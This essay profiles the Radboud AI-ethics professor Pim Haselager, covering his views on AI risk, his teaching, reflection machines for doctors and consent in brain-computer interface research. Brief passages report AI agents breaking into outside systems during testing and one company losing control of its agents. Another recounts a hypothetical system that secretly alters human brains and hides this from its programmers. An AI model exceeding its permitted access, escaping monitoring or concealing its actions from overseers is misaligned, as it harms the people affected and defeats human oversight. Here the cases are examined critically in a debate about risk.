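# Pim Haselager on teaching ethics and the societal implications of AI to AI students

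## Who is Pim Haselager, and which dangers of AI concern him?

Pim Haselager is professor of Societal Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He trained as a philosopher and psychologist and leads a research group at the university's Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. In the bachelor's and master's programmes in AI, he teaches future researchers and engineers about AI's effects on people and institutions, including effects on responsibility, privacy, work and power. He thinks they must deal with the ethical questions themselves.

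### From the human mind to AI

In *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*, an interview with Radboud's independent magazine Vox, Haselager recalled that there was no AI to study when he enrolled at university in 1978. He wanted to understand how human beings work as a species. He liked the questions in philosophy but found the answers too conceptual. Psychology had experiments, but he thought it could become a factory for them, where people forgot what the experiments were for. So he studied both, philosophy at the University of Amsterdam and psychology at the Free University, and cycled between the two.

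Computer models became part of the same project. You build a model of some mental ability, compare its behaviour with that of a real person or animal, and learn from the differences what you have not understood. Haselager started programming on a Commodore 64, an early home computer that stored data on cassette tapes. He then became interested in neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the connected cells of the brain, when people could still do the calculations by hand.

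He received his PhD from the Free University in 1995, and his publications over the next few years treat AI as a way of studying thought. Haselager (1997), in *Cognitive science and folk psychology*, took up the frame problem, which is how a thinker picks out, from everything it knows, the few things that an event makes relevant. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed thinks at once that the bus will be late, without checking whether the price of milk has changed. Programs built from explicit symbols and rules struggled to do the same. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, disputed some researchers' claim that neural networks would manage it easily because they spread each piece of information over many connections. They questioned whether such networks could ever grow large enough to handle realistic amounts of complicated, structured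 information.

His interests later moved from what AI reveals about people to how it affects them. An older biography, TEDxRadboudU's *Pim Haselager*, still gives theoretical cognitive science as his main line of research, alongside a fascination with sociable robots. His current staff page, Radboud University's *Prof. W.F.G. Haselager (Pim)*, focuses on the societal implications of AI and neuroscience. It names robotics, brain stimulation and brain-computer interfaces, which turn measured brain activity into commands for a device. The page also lists the consequences of these fields for "human self-understanding", so his earlier question remains part of his work.

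The research group he leads has a similarly wide remit. According to Radboud University's *Societal Implications of Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Neuroscience*, it studies how big data, machine learning, robots and brain reading affect society, what happens to human agency and responsibility when such systems take part in an action, and how technical and institutional design could keep innovation centred on people. Its methods include conceptual analysis, experimental philosophy (testing philosophical ideas with data from people) and value-sensitive design, which considers human values from the start of a technology's design. A job advertisement for the group, Radboud University's *Assistant Professor of Societal Implications of AI & CNS* (2023), also lists computer simulations, experiments on how people work with machines, and interviews with those affected. None of the three research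 questions mentions an AI that escapes human control, which fits what Haselager says in public.

At Radboud University, AI is grouped with psychology rather than computer science. The university's *Faculty of Social Sciences* places both the school of Psychology and AI and the Donders Centre for Cognition in that faculty. Radboud's *Bachelor's Artificial Intelligence* says the programme studies human cognition, and Study in NL's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for foreign students, lists the workings of human intelligence among the programme's three themes. In a job advertisement, Radboud counts about 800 AI students and describes the bachelor's programme as having a "strong cognitive focus". A chair like Haselager's is easy to justify there, because the students already learn psychology, and whether a doctor relies too heavily on a computer's advice, or feels less responsible for a decision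 made with it, is partly a psychological question.

### Children with a chainsaw

Haselager's fullest public statement on the dangers of AI comes from the same interview, which ran in a May issue devoted to AI (Vox, 2025). He said he was still more afraid of humans than of AI, mainly because he did not expect anyone to create genuine understanding, sentience (the capacity to feel) or general intelligence any time soon. Without those, he said, AI is powerful like a chainsaw, and people are the children holding it. AI can do a great deal of damage, but it cannot decide what it wants and does not know that it exists.

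The comparison involves two claims. One is that AI is less advanced than its promoters make out, "a lot dumber than we currently tend to believe". The other, which could be true even if the first is false, is that AI's effects go deeper than people realise. Haselager thinks AI will change human beings on a scale matched only by language, if language counts as a technology, because AI will alter the social environment that forms each person.

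Haselager worries most about who controls the technology. He asked how society can keep large companies, especially American ones, and their heads from abusing the power AI gives them, naming Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. A few months earlier, in Radboud University's *We can choose not to follow the destructive AI*, he had described two directions he rejects, the "destructive hypercapitalism" of the big American firms and the kind of social control he sees in China, where the government gathers as much data on its citizens as it can. He wants Europe to take a third way, with AI that respects human rights and protects democracy.

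Haselager sees European law as "the adult in the room", above all the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He acknowledges that the law has limits, since an adult can take one chainsaw away, but not when there are chainsaws everywhere. He also expects the third way to be profitable, with customers in countries such as India and Australia, and notes that Australia decided not to use the Chinese model DeepSeek for government work. That example is weaker than he suggests, because it shows that a government distrusts a Chinese product but not that it wants to buy a European one.

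Power over AI includes choosing what to build. The announcement of Radboud Reflects' 2025 festival talk *Infinite Solutions (and Limitations) of AI* includes the questions of why people build chatbots for lonely old people instead of robots that can change beds, and why they want AI to teach classes instead of using it for grading.

Haselager is also concerned about the opacity of AI systems. The neural networks of his youth were small enough to work through on paper. He told Vox that with today's systems, people see that they work and only afterwards ask why. He called this lack of transparency a more profound and urgent problem than superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human.

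It becomes dangerous in practice because people hand such systems decisions about money, dating, healthcare, law and policing. A medical decision support system, software that advises a doctor who remains formally in charge, only correlates data points, without any understanding of what being ill feels like. In the Donders Institute's *Donders Magazine* (2025), Haselager distinguished software that helps to spot a tumour on a scan from software that works out by itself which diagnosis is most likely. He asked who is responsible for the judgement when the second kind is used. He is working on what he calls a reflection machine, which would interrupt a user at critical moments with questions, for instance about data that supports a different diagnosis from the one the user has in mind.

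Haselager fears an "algocracy", in which algorithms make so many decisions that human oversight fades. His main Dutch example is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, partly guided by a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The example suits his argument because the software was crude by present standards. The harm came from officials who trusted it and from rules that left parents little defence, so his argument about delegating decisions to algorithms does not depend on how capable AI is or will become.

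### Superintelligence as a distraction

Haselager considers superintelligence unlikely, and he told Vox that worrying too much about it is itself dangerous because it draws attention away from the companies. He said big companies talk about superintelligence to divert attention from their responsibility for the products they release.

He had been sceptical for at least a decade. Hofman (2015), in *If superintelligence happens, how can we get it right?*, reported on a talk that Haselager, then an associate professor, gave to some 150 scientists and engineers at the chip-machine maker ASML. The talk was about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. "Let's not get paranoid," Haselager said. He thought computers might keep getting faster for years, but doubted that people's ability to build better models of cognition would keep pace.

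By 2017 his emphasis had moved to human conduct. According to Vox's *Who threatens humanity* (2017), he asked an audience of students why people fear that a superintelligence would do terrible things when they already do them to themselves, through nuclear weapons, global warming, cruelty to animals and their treatment of one another. He also made fun of the idea of a resentful machine, saying that nobody worries that a computer will one day get fed up with its tasks and demand something in return. He asked why everyone is so focused on superintelligence and not on "supermorality".

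In 2020, Haselager and Mecacci argued in *Superethics Instead of Superintelligence* that humans have plenty of intelligence and can formulate ethical rules well enough, but have too little capacity to follow them. They proposed that scientists use what they know about human weakness to build "moral crutches", technology that helps people behave as they already believe they should. Pär Segerdahl, an ethicist at Uppsala University, objected on the Ethics Blog (2020). He pictured a shopper consulting a phone about which vegetables are ethical, and asked if this person had become wiser than Socrates. He thought such apps might make people self-satisfied instead. The objection has some force against the crutches, but it doesn't challenge the claim that people struggle to follow their own principles. Haselager restated that diagnosis ("we are the problem") in 2025.

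### The view against the AI of late 2026

The remark that AI is "a lot dumber" than people believe has aged badly. In 2026, AI proofs settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in spring 2025 most people, if anything, underestimated AI. The doubt that Haselager and Van Rappard raised in 1998 has also aged badly, at least as a forecast, because neural networks did grow and now handle enormous amounts of structured information. His argument at ASML wrongly assumed that progress in AI had to wait for better theories of cognition. In 2025 he himself described systems that work before anyone knows why, so engineers had made progress without those theories.

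How the proofs affect his claim about understanding and sentience depends partly on what "understanding" means. A proof can be correct even if its author understands nothing, and it doesn't show that its author can feel. If understanding means using ideas flexibly enough to find something new, the proofs are strong evidence for it, about as strong as one would ask of a human mathematician. If it means something closer to experience, as in his remark about knowing what illness feels like, mathematics cannot settle the question, but it is also less clear why understanding in that sense should matter for safety. The step in the chainsaw argument that needs defending is from "it feels nothing" to "it will only do what its user does with it".

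In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems while companies were testing them. These incidents give critics of Haselager an obvious objection. An essay on the technology site Motherboard argued more generally that a weapon needs an evil or incompetent person to misuse it, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent with its own goals. The agents of 2026 were not superintelligent, but unlike chainsaws, they chose how to reach a result.

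The worry also applies to machines without feelings or grudges. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how researchers think about making AI do what people intend, recounts an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. A system with the goal of making people smile begins by pleasing them, then finds that drugs are more efficient, and eventually alters human brains while hiding this from its programmers. The system pursues the goal it received too well and by means nobody wanted, a possibility that Haselager's joke about the resentful computer does not address.

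In September 2026 Iris van Rooij, also a professor of AI at Radboud, and ten other academics, writers and technologists made a good case for Haselager's side in a letter to the magazine Vrij Nederland, which he did not sign. They objected to television coverage of an incident in which OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents. A break-in with the help of language models is serious, they wrote, but it does not show an independent being trying to escape. They asked whether the models had really escaped or the company had lacked proper monitoring. Agents depend on ordinary software and network connections, which people can watch and cut off. On this reading, the incidents do fit Haselager's account of the dangers, because a company started a dangerous machine and failed to guard it. The argument is persuasive about who should answer for the damage, but less so as reassurance, because people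 can cut a connection only once they notice what is passing through it.

The signatories also claimed that an AI cannot panic, because panic needs a heart, lungs and a belly. Van Oostendorp (2026), in *Kunnen bots in paniek raken?*, replied that they had given no argument for this. Panic can spread through a crowd whose members would each have stayed calm alone, and a crowd has no heart or belly. He still thought it scientifically sounder to locate the "panic" in how people interpret the agents' behaviour. He objected that the signatories presented one respectable philosophical position about feeling as an established truth. The same objection applies to Haselager's confidence that understanding and sentience are far off.

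The claim about companies' motives has become harder to defend in its simple form. Van Gameren (2026) reported in *Voxprof* that several heads of AI companies had called for slower development after the incidents. A firm that only wanted to distract the public from its products would be unlikely to draw attention to their failures, though calling for a slowdown requires little of a firm until someone acts on it. The worry also has sources outside the companies. *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* mentions a 2025 public statement that demanded a moratorium on superintelligence, and warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Even if every company raised the subject in bad faith, the danger could still be real.

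Haselager is more convincing when he says that public attention is limited and that present harms deserve more of it. But those harms overlap with the dangers of superintelligence more than he allows. He ranks opacity above superintelligence, but a company that cannot explain why its system works will also struggle to predict what the system will do when nobody is watching. Someone who fears superintelligence would want to solve the problem of opacity just as urgently as he does.

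## What do his courses on societal implications and robot ethics cover?

The courses Haselager lists by name are about robots and minds. In his older profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he gives Introduction to Robotics, Philosophy of Cognitive Science, Neurophilosophy, and Conscious and Unconscious Processes as examples of his teaching in AI, cognitive neuroscience and psychology. He has also taught courses at the University of the State of São Paulo in Brazil and the University of Trento in Italy.

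Radboud's AI programmes also include courses whose titles are closer to the subject of his chair. Radboud University's *Overview of the Bachelor's Programme* for 2018–2019 includes Introduction Robotics in the first year and Theoretical Cognitive Science 1: foundations and implications in the second. *BSc in Artificial Intelligence*, a listing for prospective students, includes a second-year course called Societal Impact of AI. Master's students take Ethics for AI because, according to Radboud University's *The Curriculum*, every AI professional should know about the field's "ethical, legal, and societal impact". These lists don't include teachers' names, and neither they nor his profile include readings, assignments or exams. His research is the best guide to what he might teach in such courses, but it doesn't show what he put on a syllabus.

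Some slides Haselager made for an outside audience, available on the website of the carers' network Eurocarers, give an idea of how he introduces AI to newcomers. He starts with the first supercomputer in 1964 and the victories of machines at chess and Go. He then sorts AI by what it does (classify, react, generate, predict) and distinguishes producing text from understanding it. Near the end, he covers European law and the danger that people rely on a system too much.

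In the same slides he uses the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that intelligence and sentience are independent, so either can advance without the other. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book Haselager discussed at ASML, the term instead means that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Haselager had asked years earlier when a goal belongs to the robot that pursues it, and neither claim settles that question.

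### Whose goals does a robot have?

Engineers usually call a robot autonomous if it can do its task without someone steering it, as a robot vacuum cleaner can. Philosophers tend to mean that it can choose its own goals, which the vacuum cleaner can't do, because its manufacturer decided that it should clean. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005), Haselager wrote that this difference kept the two groups from having a proper debate. He proposed that both could work on the question of what makes a goal a system's own.

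Being able to choose is not enough, because a programmer can give a robot ten goals and a rule for picking one, and the robot then picks by the programmer's rule. Haselager looked for the answer in the body. An animal has to keep its body stable to stay alive, so finding food matters to it. A robot can drive to a charger when its battery runs low, but usually a designer has added this behaviour so that the robot can continue somebody else's task.

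One difficulty for Haselager's view is that a robot that repairs itself, finds its own energy and stops working for good if it fails to do so would seem to meet the condition for having its own goals. If its body must also be alive in some further sense, the argument needs an account of life as well. The view also leaves some questions about blame open. A dog has its own goals, yet its owner pays when it bites someone. Whether a robot's goals are its own may therefore matter much more in philosophy than in court.

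Radboud University's list of Haselager's publications includes work on how people attribute responsibility when a robot fails, and on whether it matters to them that the robot seems not to have tried. People who blame a robot because it seems lazy may overlook the responsibility of those who built it.

### Can you tell that you did it?

A brain-computer interface raises a similar doubt about a human being. People who lift an arm normally know that they lifted it because they meant to, and they feel and see the arm move. When they steer a wheelchair through measured brain activity, they still have the intention and see the result, but they don't have the bodily feeling because no muscle moves.

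Haselager argues in *Did I do that?* (2013) that users of brain-controlled devices can misjudge whether they caused a movement. Brain signals are noisy and vary a lot, both between people and in the same person from one moment to the next, so engineers add intelligence to the device to compensate for errors. A wheelchair might steer around a table by itself, for example. If the user wanted to go left and the chair goes left, perhaps the software misread the signal and turned because of the table. The user can't tell whether this happened, and so can take credit for a movement that the software produced or disown one that they caused.

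A wheelchair user has much less to compare the result with than a driver does. Modern cars also correct their drivers all the time, and hardly any drivers doubt that they are driving, but they hold the wheel and can feel when it resists. For the wheelchair, a log could record which component caused the turn, and a light or a sound could alert the user when the software steps in. These would solve part of the problem, if someone on the design team thought of them. Neither would settle how much blame a user deserves for an accident they sincerely believe they did not cause.

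### A machine that asks questions

Decision support systems raise doubts about who really made a decision. European law is meant to keep a person in charge. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems can override them. In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) shared this aim but doubted that people could maintain this oversight. Doctors get tired or bored, and their attention wanes. They may end up only formally approving a decision that the software made in practice, while still bearing responsibility for it.

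Their remedy, the reflection machine, is a second program that recommends nothing. It receives the patient's data, the first program's recommendation and possibly some information about the doctor's behaviour, such as how long the doctor took. Then it puts questions to the doctor, based on

- the weakest evidence for the decision that the doctor has accepted,
- the strongest evidence for the alternative, and
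- missing evidence, for instance from a test nobody has done, that could have changed the recommendation.

The doctor can change the decision or keep it, ideally with better reasons than before. The paper describes the first program as thinking "for" the doctor and the reflection machine as thinking "against" them.

The paper's example is chronic low back pain, where doctors do not know the cause in 85 to 90% of patients and disagree about treatment. A tool developed in Nijmegen uses questionnaires and earlier patients' results one year after treatment to predict who will benefit from surgery, from a combined physical and psychological programme, or from no specialist treatment. Orthopaedic surgeons rate it very helpful, although most know it can encourage tunnel vision.

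In the paper's example, a 40-year-old man had been in pain for over a year. He took morphine, could not work and needed help getting dressed. The tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to the combined programme. His mood improved, but the pain stayed. A physiotherapist there then suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, which fitted the way he leaned forward and the pain that spread to his legs when he walked. An MRI confirmed it, and three months after surgery his symptoms had gone.

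A reflection machine would have had to ask the physiotherapist's question earlier, and it may not have been able to. Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction tool cannot deal properly with lesser-known cases because it has little or no data on them. A reflection machine that learns from the same records will have trouble with the same patients. The example is also a case whose good outcome is already known. If the 28% is accurate, most patients with that prediction would not benefit from surgery, and a machine that raises doubts every time will sometimes lead a surgeon to abandon a correct decision. Only a trial that counts decisions changed for the better and for the worse could show whether the questions do more good than harm.

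In 2023 the back-pain version was still hypothetical. An earlier prototype had handled four multiple-choice cases, two medical and two legal, in which every answer was plausible. When the program assigned low confidence to a user's answer, it generated a question about a factor the user might have overlooked. This showed that such a program can produce sensible questions with very little expert knowledge, but not whether they improve anyone's decisions.

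Radboud students have also worked on this. *Falsification Machines and Meaningful Human Control*, a student thesis, describes an experiment on whether questions meant to refute a user's decision give the user more control over it. In a simulation of preventive frisking by the police, participants generally liked being interrupted and found questions about their own certainty the most relevant. That is encouraging for the designers, but people can like a question without changing their decision. A later paper by Fischer, Schraffenberger, Haselager and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, classifies the questions that such a machine might ask.

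### An illustration: the student and the hospital

An AI student who joins a team building a tool like the Nijmegen one for another hospital can start from Haselager's remark to Vox that such software "just correlates data points".

If the new tool also gives a patient a 28% chance of benefiting from surgery, the student has to ask which earlier patients this number comes from. Surgeons chose whom to operate on, so the surgical records mostly describe people who looked like good candidates. For a patient who resembles none of them, a low percentage may reflect a lack of data more than a poor outlook. The team therefore has to decide whether to show how many similar patients the percentage is based on, and whether the tool should give no prediction when there are too few.

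The student also needs a definition of success. The Nijmegen tool counts treatment as successful if the patient's symptoms have become acceptable to them, and as a failure if severe disability and pain persist. Some patients will fall in between, and how the team classifies them changes the percentage on the doctor's screen. The team's choice is therefore partly a judgment about how much pain is acceptable.

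The next topic is responsibility. Haselager and colleagues expected that patients whom the tool steers away from surgery would see physician assistants, who know less about surgery, and would find it hard to get back to a surgeon. If the tool is wrong about a patient, it may be unclear who is responsible, because the surgeon never met the patient and the assistant followed the procedure. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, proposes that hospitals specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what authority to reverse it. A student could apply this by building in a named reviewer, a record of the review and a way for the assistant or the patient to ask for a surgeon.

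The doctor's own judgement is the hardest part to design for. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, warns of automation bias, where a doctor accepts the software's suggestion despite evidence against it, and of confirmation bias, where a doctor trusts the software only when it agrees with their first assessment. Reducing one can worsen the other. Automation bias is the greater danger if the doctor sees the prediction before examining the patient, but having to enter a diagnosis first can lead to confirmation bias because the doctor then has a view to defend.

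Having the doctor enter a diagnosis before seeing the prediction still seems the better choice, because the hospital then has two separate judgements and can check later which was right more often. A reflection machine can also question the doctor when the two disagree or when the doctor accepts the prediction within a few seconds. The machine shouldn't ask every time, because people get used to repeated questions and stop responding to them.

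Haselager's remark relies too heavily on the word "just". Correlations may well predict recovery better than an experienced surgeon can, and a patient would be foolish to refuse an accurate prediction because the software has never experienced back pain. The danger is that the correlation will fail for a patient in a hospital where nobody is responsible for noticing.

### Students who let AI have the ideas

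Haselager does not want to ban generative AI for students. He told Vox that they have to learn to work with it to become responsible professionals. But his students tell him that they use it to generate ideas, and he thinks they are fooling themselves. In his view, they trade a unique perspective for "the equivalent of a Big Mac", give their own ideas away and never find out what they think. He hardly uses ChatGPT himself. He recalled the bad two-line poems his mother used to write herself for Sinterklaas, the Dutch gift-giving feast in December. He thinks twenty pages of perfectly fine verse from ChatGPT would have missed the point.

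The Sinterklaas poems make Haselager's case look stronger than it is, because a family wants such a poem for who wrote it. The back-pain patient needs somebody to ask about missing records, but doesn't care who thought of it first. Students still need practice at finding such questions, because one day the chatbot may miss one. This is a better argument against handing over the work than the uniqueness of each student's perspective.

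The best objection comes from a system similar to his own invention. If a program can make a doctor think harder by asking questions, a program should be able to do the same for a student. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an AI agent that does this. A person with a decision to make first writes down their thoughts alone, and moves on only when they feel they have shared enough. The agent then sorts these thoughts by type, such as those that draw on past experience, estimates how far the person has developed each one, and asks questions that build on what they wrote. Someone who uses AI this way still comes up with their own ideas, and may learn more about what they think than they would have alone.

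Haselager could fairly reply that his students were describing a different practice, asking a chatbot for ideas and picking one. But then his complaint is about the order of work, and a teacher can address that by asking students for a page of their own notes before they use the chatbot. The program would still influence what students think about, because its designers chose the types of thought it looks for, but a teacher also influences them by asking a good question in a seminar.

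## Why should AI researchers deal with ethics themselves?

Haselager wants researchers to help assess the ethics of their own projects rather than leave this entirely to an outside ethicist. He made the case most fully in two articles on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), written with people from that field. The articles predate the current wave of AI, but they explain what a researcher should do far more specifically than his interviews do.

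### Asking a patient who cannot speak

*A note on ethical aspects of BCI* (Haselager, Vlek and colleagues, 2009) starts with patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can only blink and move their eyes up and down. Patients with the complete form cannot move at all, and a brain-computer interface (BCI) might be their only way to communicate. At the time, only two patients had used a BCI at home for private communication without an expert present, and no completely locked-in patient had managed to use one.

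A patient who joins a study must give informed consent, which means understanding the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, and then agreeing freely. But it can be very hard to tell whether a locked-in patient has agreed, because a weak movement might mean yes, confusion or nothing, and observers tend to see the answer they expect.

The remedy that Haselager and colleagues proposed is careful experimental design. Researchers should

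- ask one clear question at a time and allow the same time for each answer,
- ask every question in a positive and a negative form if the patient can only signal "yes", varying which form comes first,
- have colleagues score a video of the patient's responses without knowing the questions, and
- mix in "stupid questions", to which everyone knows the answer.

There must be enough of these control questions to rule out luck. A patient whose responses were random would get all of five yes-or-no questions right once in 32 attempts, and all of ten about once in a thousand. Even a perfect score shows only that the patient can hear and answer simple questions. Haselager and colleagues suggested comprehension questions to check whether the patient also understands what an operation on the skull involves.

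They also wanted researchers to ask for consent again during the study, because patients may change their minds and be unable or reluctant to say so. If a patient is legally incompetent, a representative gives consent, but the researchers must still seek the patient's own agreement where they can and respect a refusal.

Weighing the risks is harder. Electrodes on the scalp can cause skin infections. Implants require surgery, and as of 2009 their cables left a permanent opening in the body. One ethicist had proposed allowing only uses whose expected benefits clearly outweigh the risks. Haselager and colleagues replied that researchers did not yet know how much benefit to expect. They added that a patient about to lose all communication might reasonably accept almost any risk, but they offered no better rule. An outside ethicist would face the same problem, since only further research could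 show how often the device works.

### Nobody understands the whole device

A BCI team may include mathematicians, engineers, psychologists, neuroscientists and surgeons, each of whom understands part of the project. An engineer may be content to measure a difference between two mental tasks without knowing how the brain produces it, which a neuroscientist would find unsatisfactory. The person who talks to the family may not have the best overview of the project. The Declaration of Helsinki, the standard code for medical research on human subjects, focuses on a single competent individual who is responsible. Haselager and colleagues thought this does not work for such a team.

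They compared the danger to the Abilene paradox, in which a family eats a bad dinner in Abilene, Texas, because each member believes the others want to go. In a BCI team, the surgeon might assume that the engineers would have mentioned a problem, while the engineers assume that the surgeon has checked.

Intensive care units, where different specialists also share a patient, were a second comparison. In one study, staff came into conflict with each other in 48% of cases, twice the rate of conflicts within families. Unlike nurses, many BCI experts don't spend much time with the patient, and Haselager and colleagues worried that this makes them feel less responsible, even though their knowledge may be crucial to a particular moral decision. Differences in rank can also keep junior team members from speaking up.

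They advised asking which team members should be present when the patient and family make a decision, and holding a meeting beforehand to discuss conflicts and develop a consensus. The meeting could backfire, since the family in the story had a consensus too. A team that wants to agree before it meets the patient may suppress the doubts of its most junior engineer, so it would be safer for everyone to write down their doubts before anyone speaks.

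*Ethical Issues in Brain-Computer Interface Research, Development, and Dissemination* (Vlek and colleagues, 2012), which Haselager co-authored, took the same approach to a wider set of problems. At a BCI meeting in Asilomar, California, in 2010, six panellists from laboratories and companies discussed four cases inspired by current laboratory experience. The topics included the representation of people who have trouble communicating, and conflicts between a patient's treatment and the interests of the research. Vlek and colleagues concluded that such issues "may confront any member" of a typical team, and encouraged the field to address them as they occur. This is the clearest statement of Haselager's position in the two articles, because it makes the whole team responsible for dealing with ethical issues during the work.

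### What to tell journalists

The 2009 article treats publicity as part of informed consent because patients form their hopes before they meet a researcher. A family that has seen a headline about "reading" a paralysed man's mind may believe that BCIs already work for people who cannot communicate in any other way.

Haselager and colleagues advised researchers to be extremely reluctant to speculate to the press about anything more than three to five years away, or anything that depends on unforeseeable breakthroughs. They also warned against catchy titles that promise too much. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they held scientists partly responsible for likely misunderstandings of their words. This standard is demanding, since scientists do not write the headlines. It also runs against their interests because, as Haselager and colleagues acknowledged, publicity helps to win grants.

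The advice works better for promises than for warnings. The same article says that people need to identify problematic developments before they arise, and someone warning that employers might monitor brain activity may have to look more than five years ahead. Predictions that something will not happen, such as Haselager's own about superintelligence, can also mislead the public.

Some evidence on consent is reassuring. In interviews for *Psychosocial and Ethical Aspects in Non-Invasive EEG-Based BCI Research*, most of 19 users were content with their participation and felt well informed. Users complained about long preparations, uncomfortable caps and problems with control. But all of them could give an interview, so their answers are weak evidence about patients who can barely signal yes.

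### The argument in steps

Neither article is about AI in general, and neither sets out a formal argument. A reconstruction of the argument for AI needs some premises that Haselager does not state:

1. Technical choices in research often contain moral choices. (Supplied, though the consent protocol is a good example.)
2. The people who make these choices know things about them that others do not. (Stated in part, in the remark that a technical expert's view may be crucial.)
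3. Someone must identify problems before they arise, because a review afterwards comes too late. (He states the first half. The second is supplied.)
4. Therefore, researchers must deal with ethical questions during their research. (He states this for BCI teams. The step to all AI research is supplied.)

The first premise is the easiest to defend. The number of control questions is a statistical matter, but it also determines how sure a team must be before it operates on someone who may not have agreed to the operation.

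The second argument supports less than it seems to. An engineer may know how often a brain-computer interface misreads a signal without knowing what one misread answer means to a family. The fragmentation that worried Haselager and colleagues is a reason for every team member to speak up, but it doesn't entitle any of them to make the final decision.

The third premise runs into a problem that the writer David Collingridge described in 1980. People can most easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet understand its effects, and by the time they do, it has become hard to control. This is a good reason to start early, but also to be wary of early predictions. Researchers who keep watching for effects during the work can at least notice unexpected ones sooner than a committee that reads the final report.

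Traditional ways of governing research also often fail to address the challenges of AI and data science, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). Better review committees might help, but the institute also reports that AI accounts for more than 4% of all published research, which is far too much for outside ethicists to follow choice by choice.

Haselager later extended the conclusion to AI, though with less argument. According to Hofman's report of the 2015 talk at ASML, Haselager said with a wink that a company like ASML would carry part of the blame if superintelligence took over. In 2025 he told Vox that universities play a vital role in helping students turn scientific knowledge into products that improve society "rather than degrade it". The same year, he praised a master's track at Radboud University for training AI specialists to advise on responsible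 innovation, considering the user's point of view and regulations as well as the technical side.

### Should science and ethics stay apart?

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga (2021), in *Research in AI has Implications for Society*, want a division of labour similar to the separation of powers in a state. Scientists produce knowledge, ethicists evaluate its implications, and politicians decide how society may use it. They argue that merging science and ethics leads to premature restrictions that stifle research, and exposes ethics to the interests of science and, in AI, of large companies. They also cite the view that scientists are often not in the best position to judge the consequences of their own work.

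One example Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga give is a 2020 paper on using facial recognition to predict criminality. A coalition of critics urged Springer Nature to withdraw its offer to publish the paper, and the publisher said it would not publish it. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga object that this happened before anyone could properly evaluate the paper as science. They would let the researchers carry on and leave it to politics to regulate how people apply the results.

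The example does not help them much, because the critics also said that the methods were unsound, which is a scientific complaint. Criminal records cover only the people police and courts have dealt with, so a program trained on these records partly learns who gets caught. Treating them as a measure of criminality is both a technical and a moral choice, and the researchers make it long before an ethicist sees the result.

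The treatment of research subjects is less disputed. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga call it uncontroversial that scientists should conduct research ethically, and the 2009 consent protocol is an example of this. They disagree with Haselager's approach mainly about the wider effects of research, such as what the police do with an accurate facial recognition system. It makes sense to separate research from decisions about these effects, because a team that profits from a product should not decide whether society allows it. Haselager can accept this, since he also wants European law to restrain the companies. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga encourage collaboration across the three domains, and object mainly to leaving scientists to anticipate harms alone.

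Their worry about interests applies to the 2012 article. All six panellists came from BCI laboratories and companies, so they had reasons to want the field to succeed. They may have been well placed to see problems inside a project but less inclined to ask whether the money would help patients more if spent on simpler devices. An outside ethicist on a company's payroll has a similar difficulty, though, because independence depends more on who pays and who can stop a project than on what someone studied.

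*ELSA Labs for responsible AI* describes a related trade-off. Some approaches turn ethical and social concerns into design practices but risk overlooking power, while others are good at dialogue but struggle to change the design. Haselager's articles are closer to the first kind. They explain how a researcher can question a patient, but offer little help to an engineer whose employer makes money from the harm. His later worry about the power of companies addresses the larger problem, but gives that engineer no practical guidance. A junior employee who objects may miss a promotion or lose their job, so a duty to object is unfair without some protection for those who do.

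### Do researchers know enough about ethics?

The website BioEdge reported that James Harland, an Australian computational scientist, proposed formal training in moral philosophy for machine learning researchers. He argued that researchers are often experts in a narrow area and may have no training in moral reasoning.

AI researchers' gaps in ethics are a good reason to teach them, but a weak reason to keep them out, because ethicists have gaps too. A moral philosopher may know what valid consent requires and still be unable to tell whether a signal meant yes. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) distinguishes ethics and AI, ethics in AI, and ethics of AI, and argues that they call for different expertise. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether engineers or philosophers are better at AI ethics without specifying the task.

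Haselager and Mecacci's diagnosis is that people fail to follow their own principles. In 2025 Haselager told Vox that one can write wonderful ethical principles, but that people are lazy. If he is right, this applies to researchers too, and they are under pressure to win grants. A course in moral philosophy might then mainly give them more principles that they don't follow.

The 2009 article contains a better answer than his later statements. If a colleague scores a video without knowing the question, the team's hope that the patient will say yes cannot bias the score. This procedure is a "moral crutch" in the sense he and Mecacci later proposed, and it needs no new technology. Teaching engineers to design such procedures may improve their conduct more than teaching them moral theories.

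One could test this with computing students. Some would study moral theory, some would practice designing safeguards, and the rest would do neither. Months later, all of them would get a project with a hidden defect, such as a medical dataset with hardly any older patients, and no mention of ethics. One could then count how many notice the defect, how many report it, and how many still report it when this means missing a deadline. An essay would measure less, because students would know from the question that there is a moral problem to find.

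### An ethicist in the laboratory

Researchers can also work with an ethicist inside their lab, rather than handle ethics alone or leave it to an outside ethicist. The Transmitter's *Every neuroscience lab needs an ethicist* recommends this because the ethical issues in neuroscience are usually new and unresolved, and scientists need help with them as they come up. At Radboud, according to NOLAI's *Focus area Ethics of the National Education Lab AI*, an ethics team works closely with AI developers, teachers and scientists on technology for primary and secondary schools, partly so that its findings can influence practice immediately.

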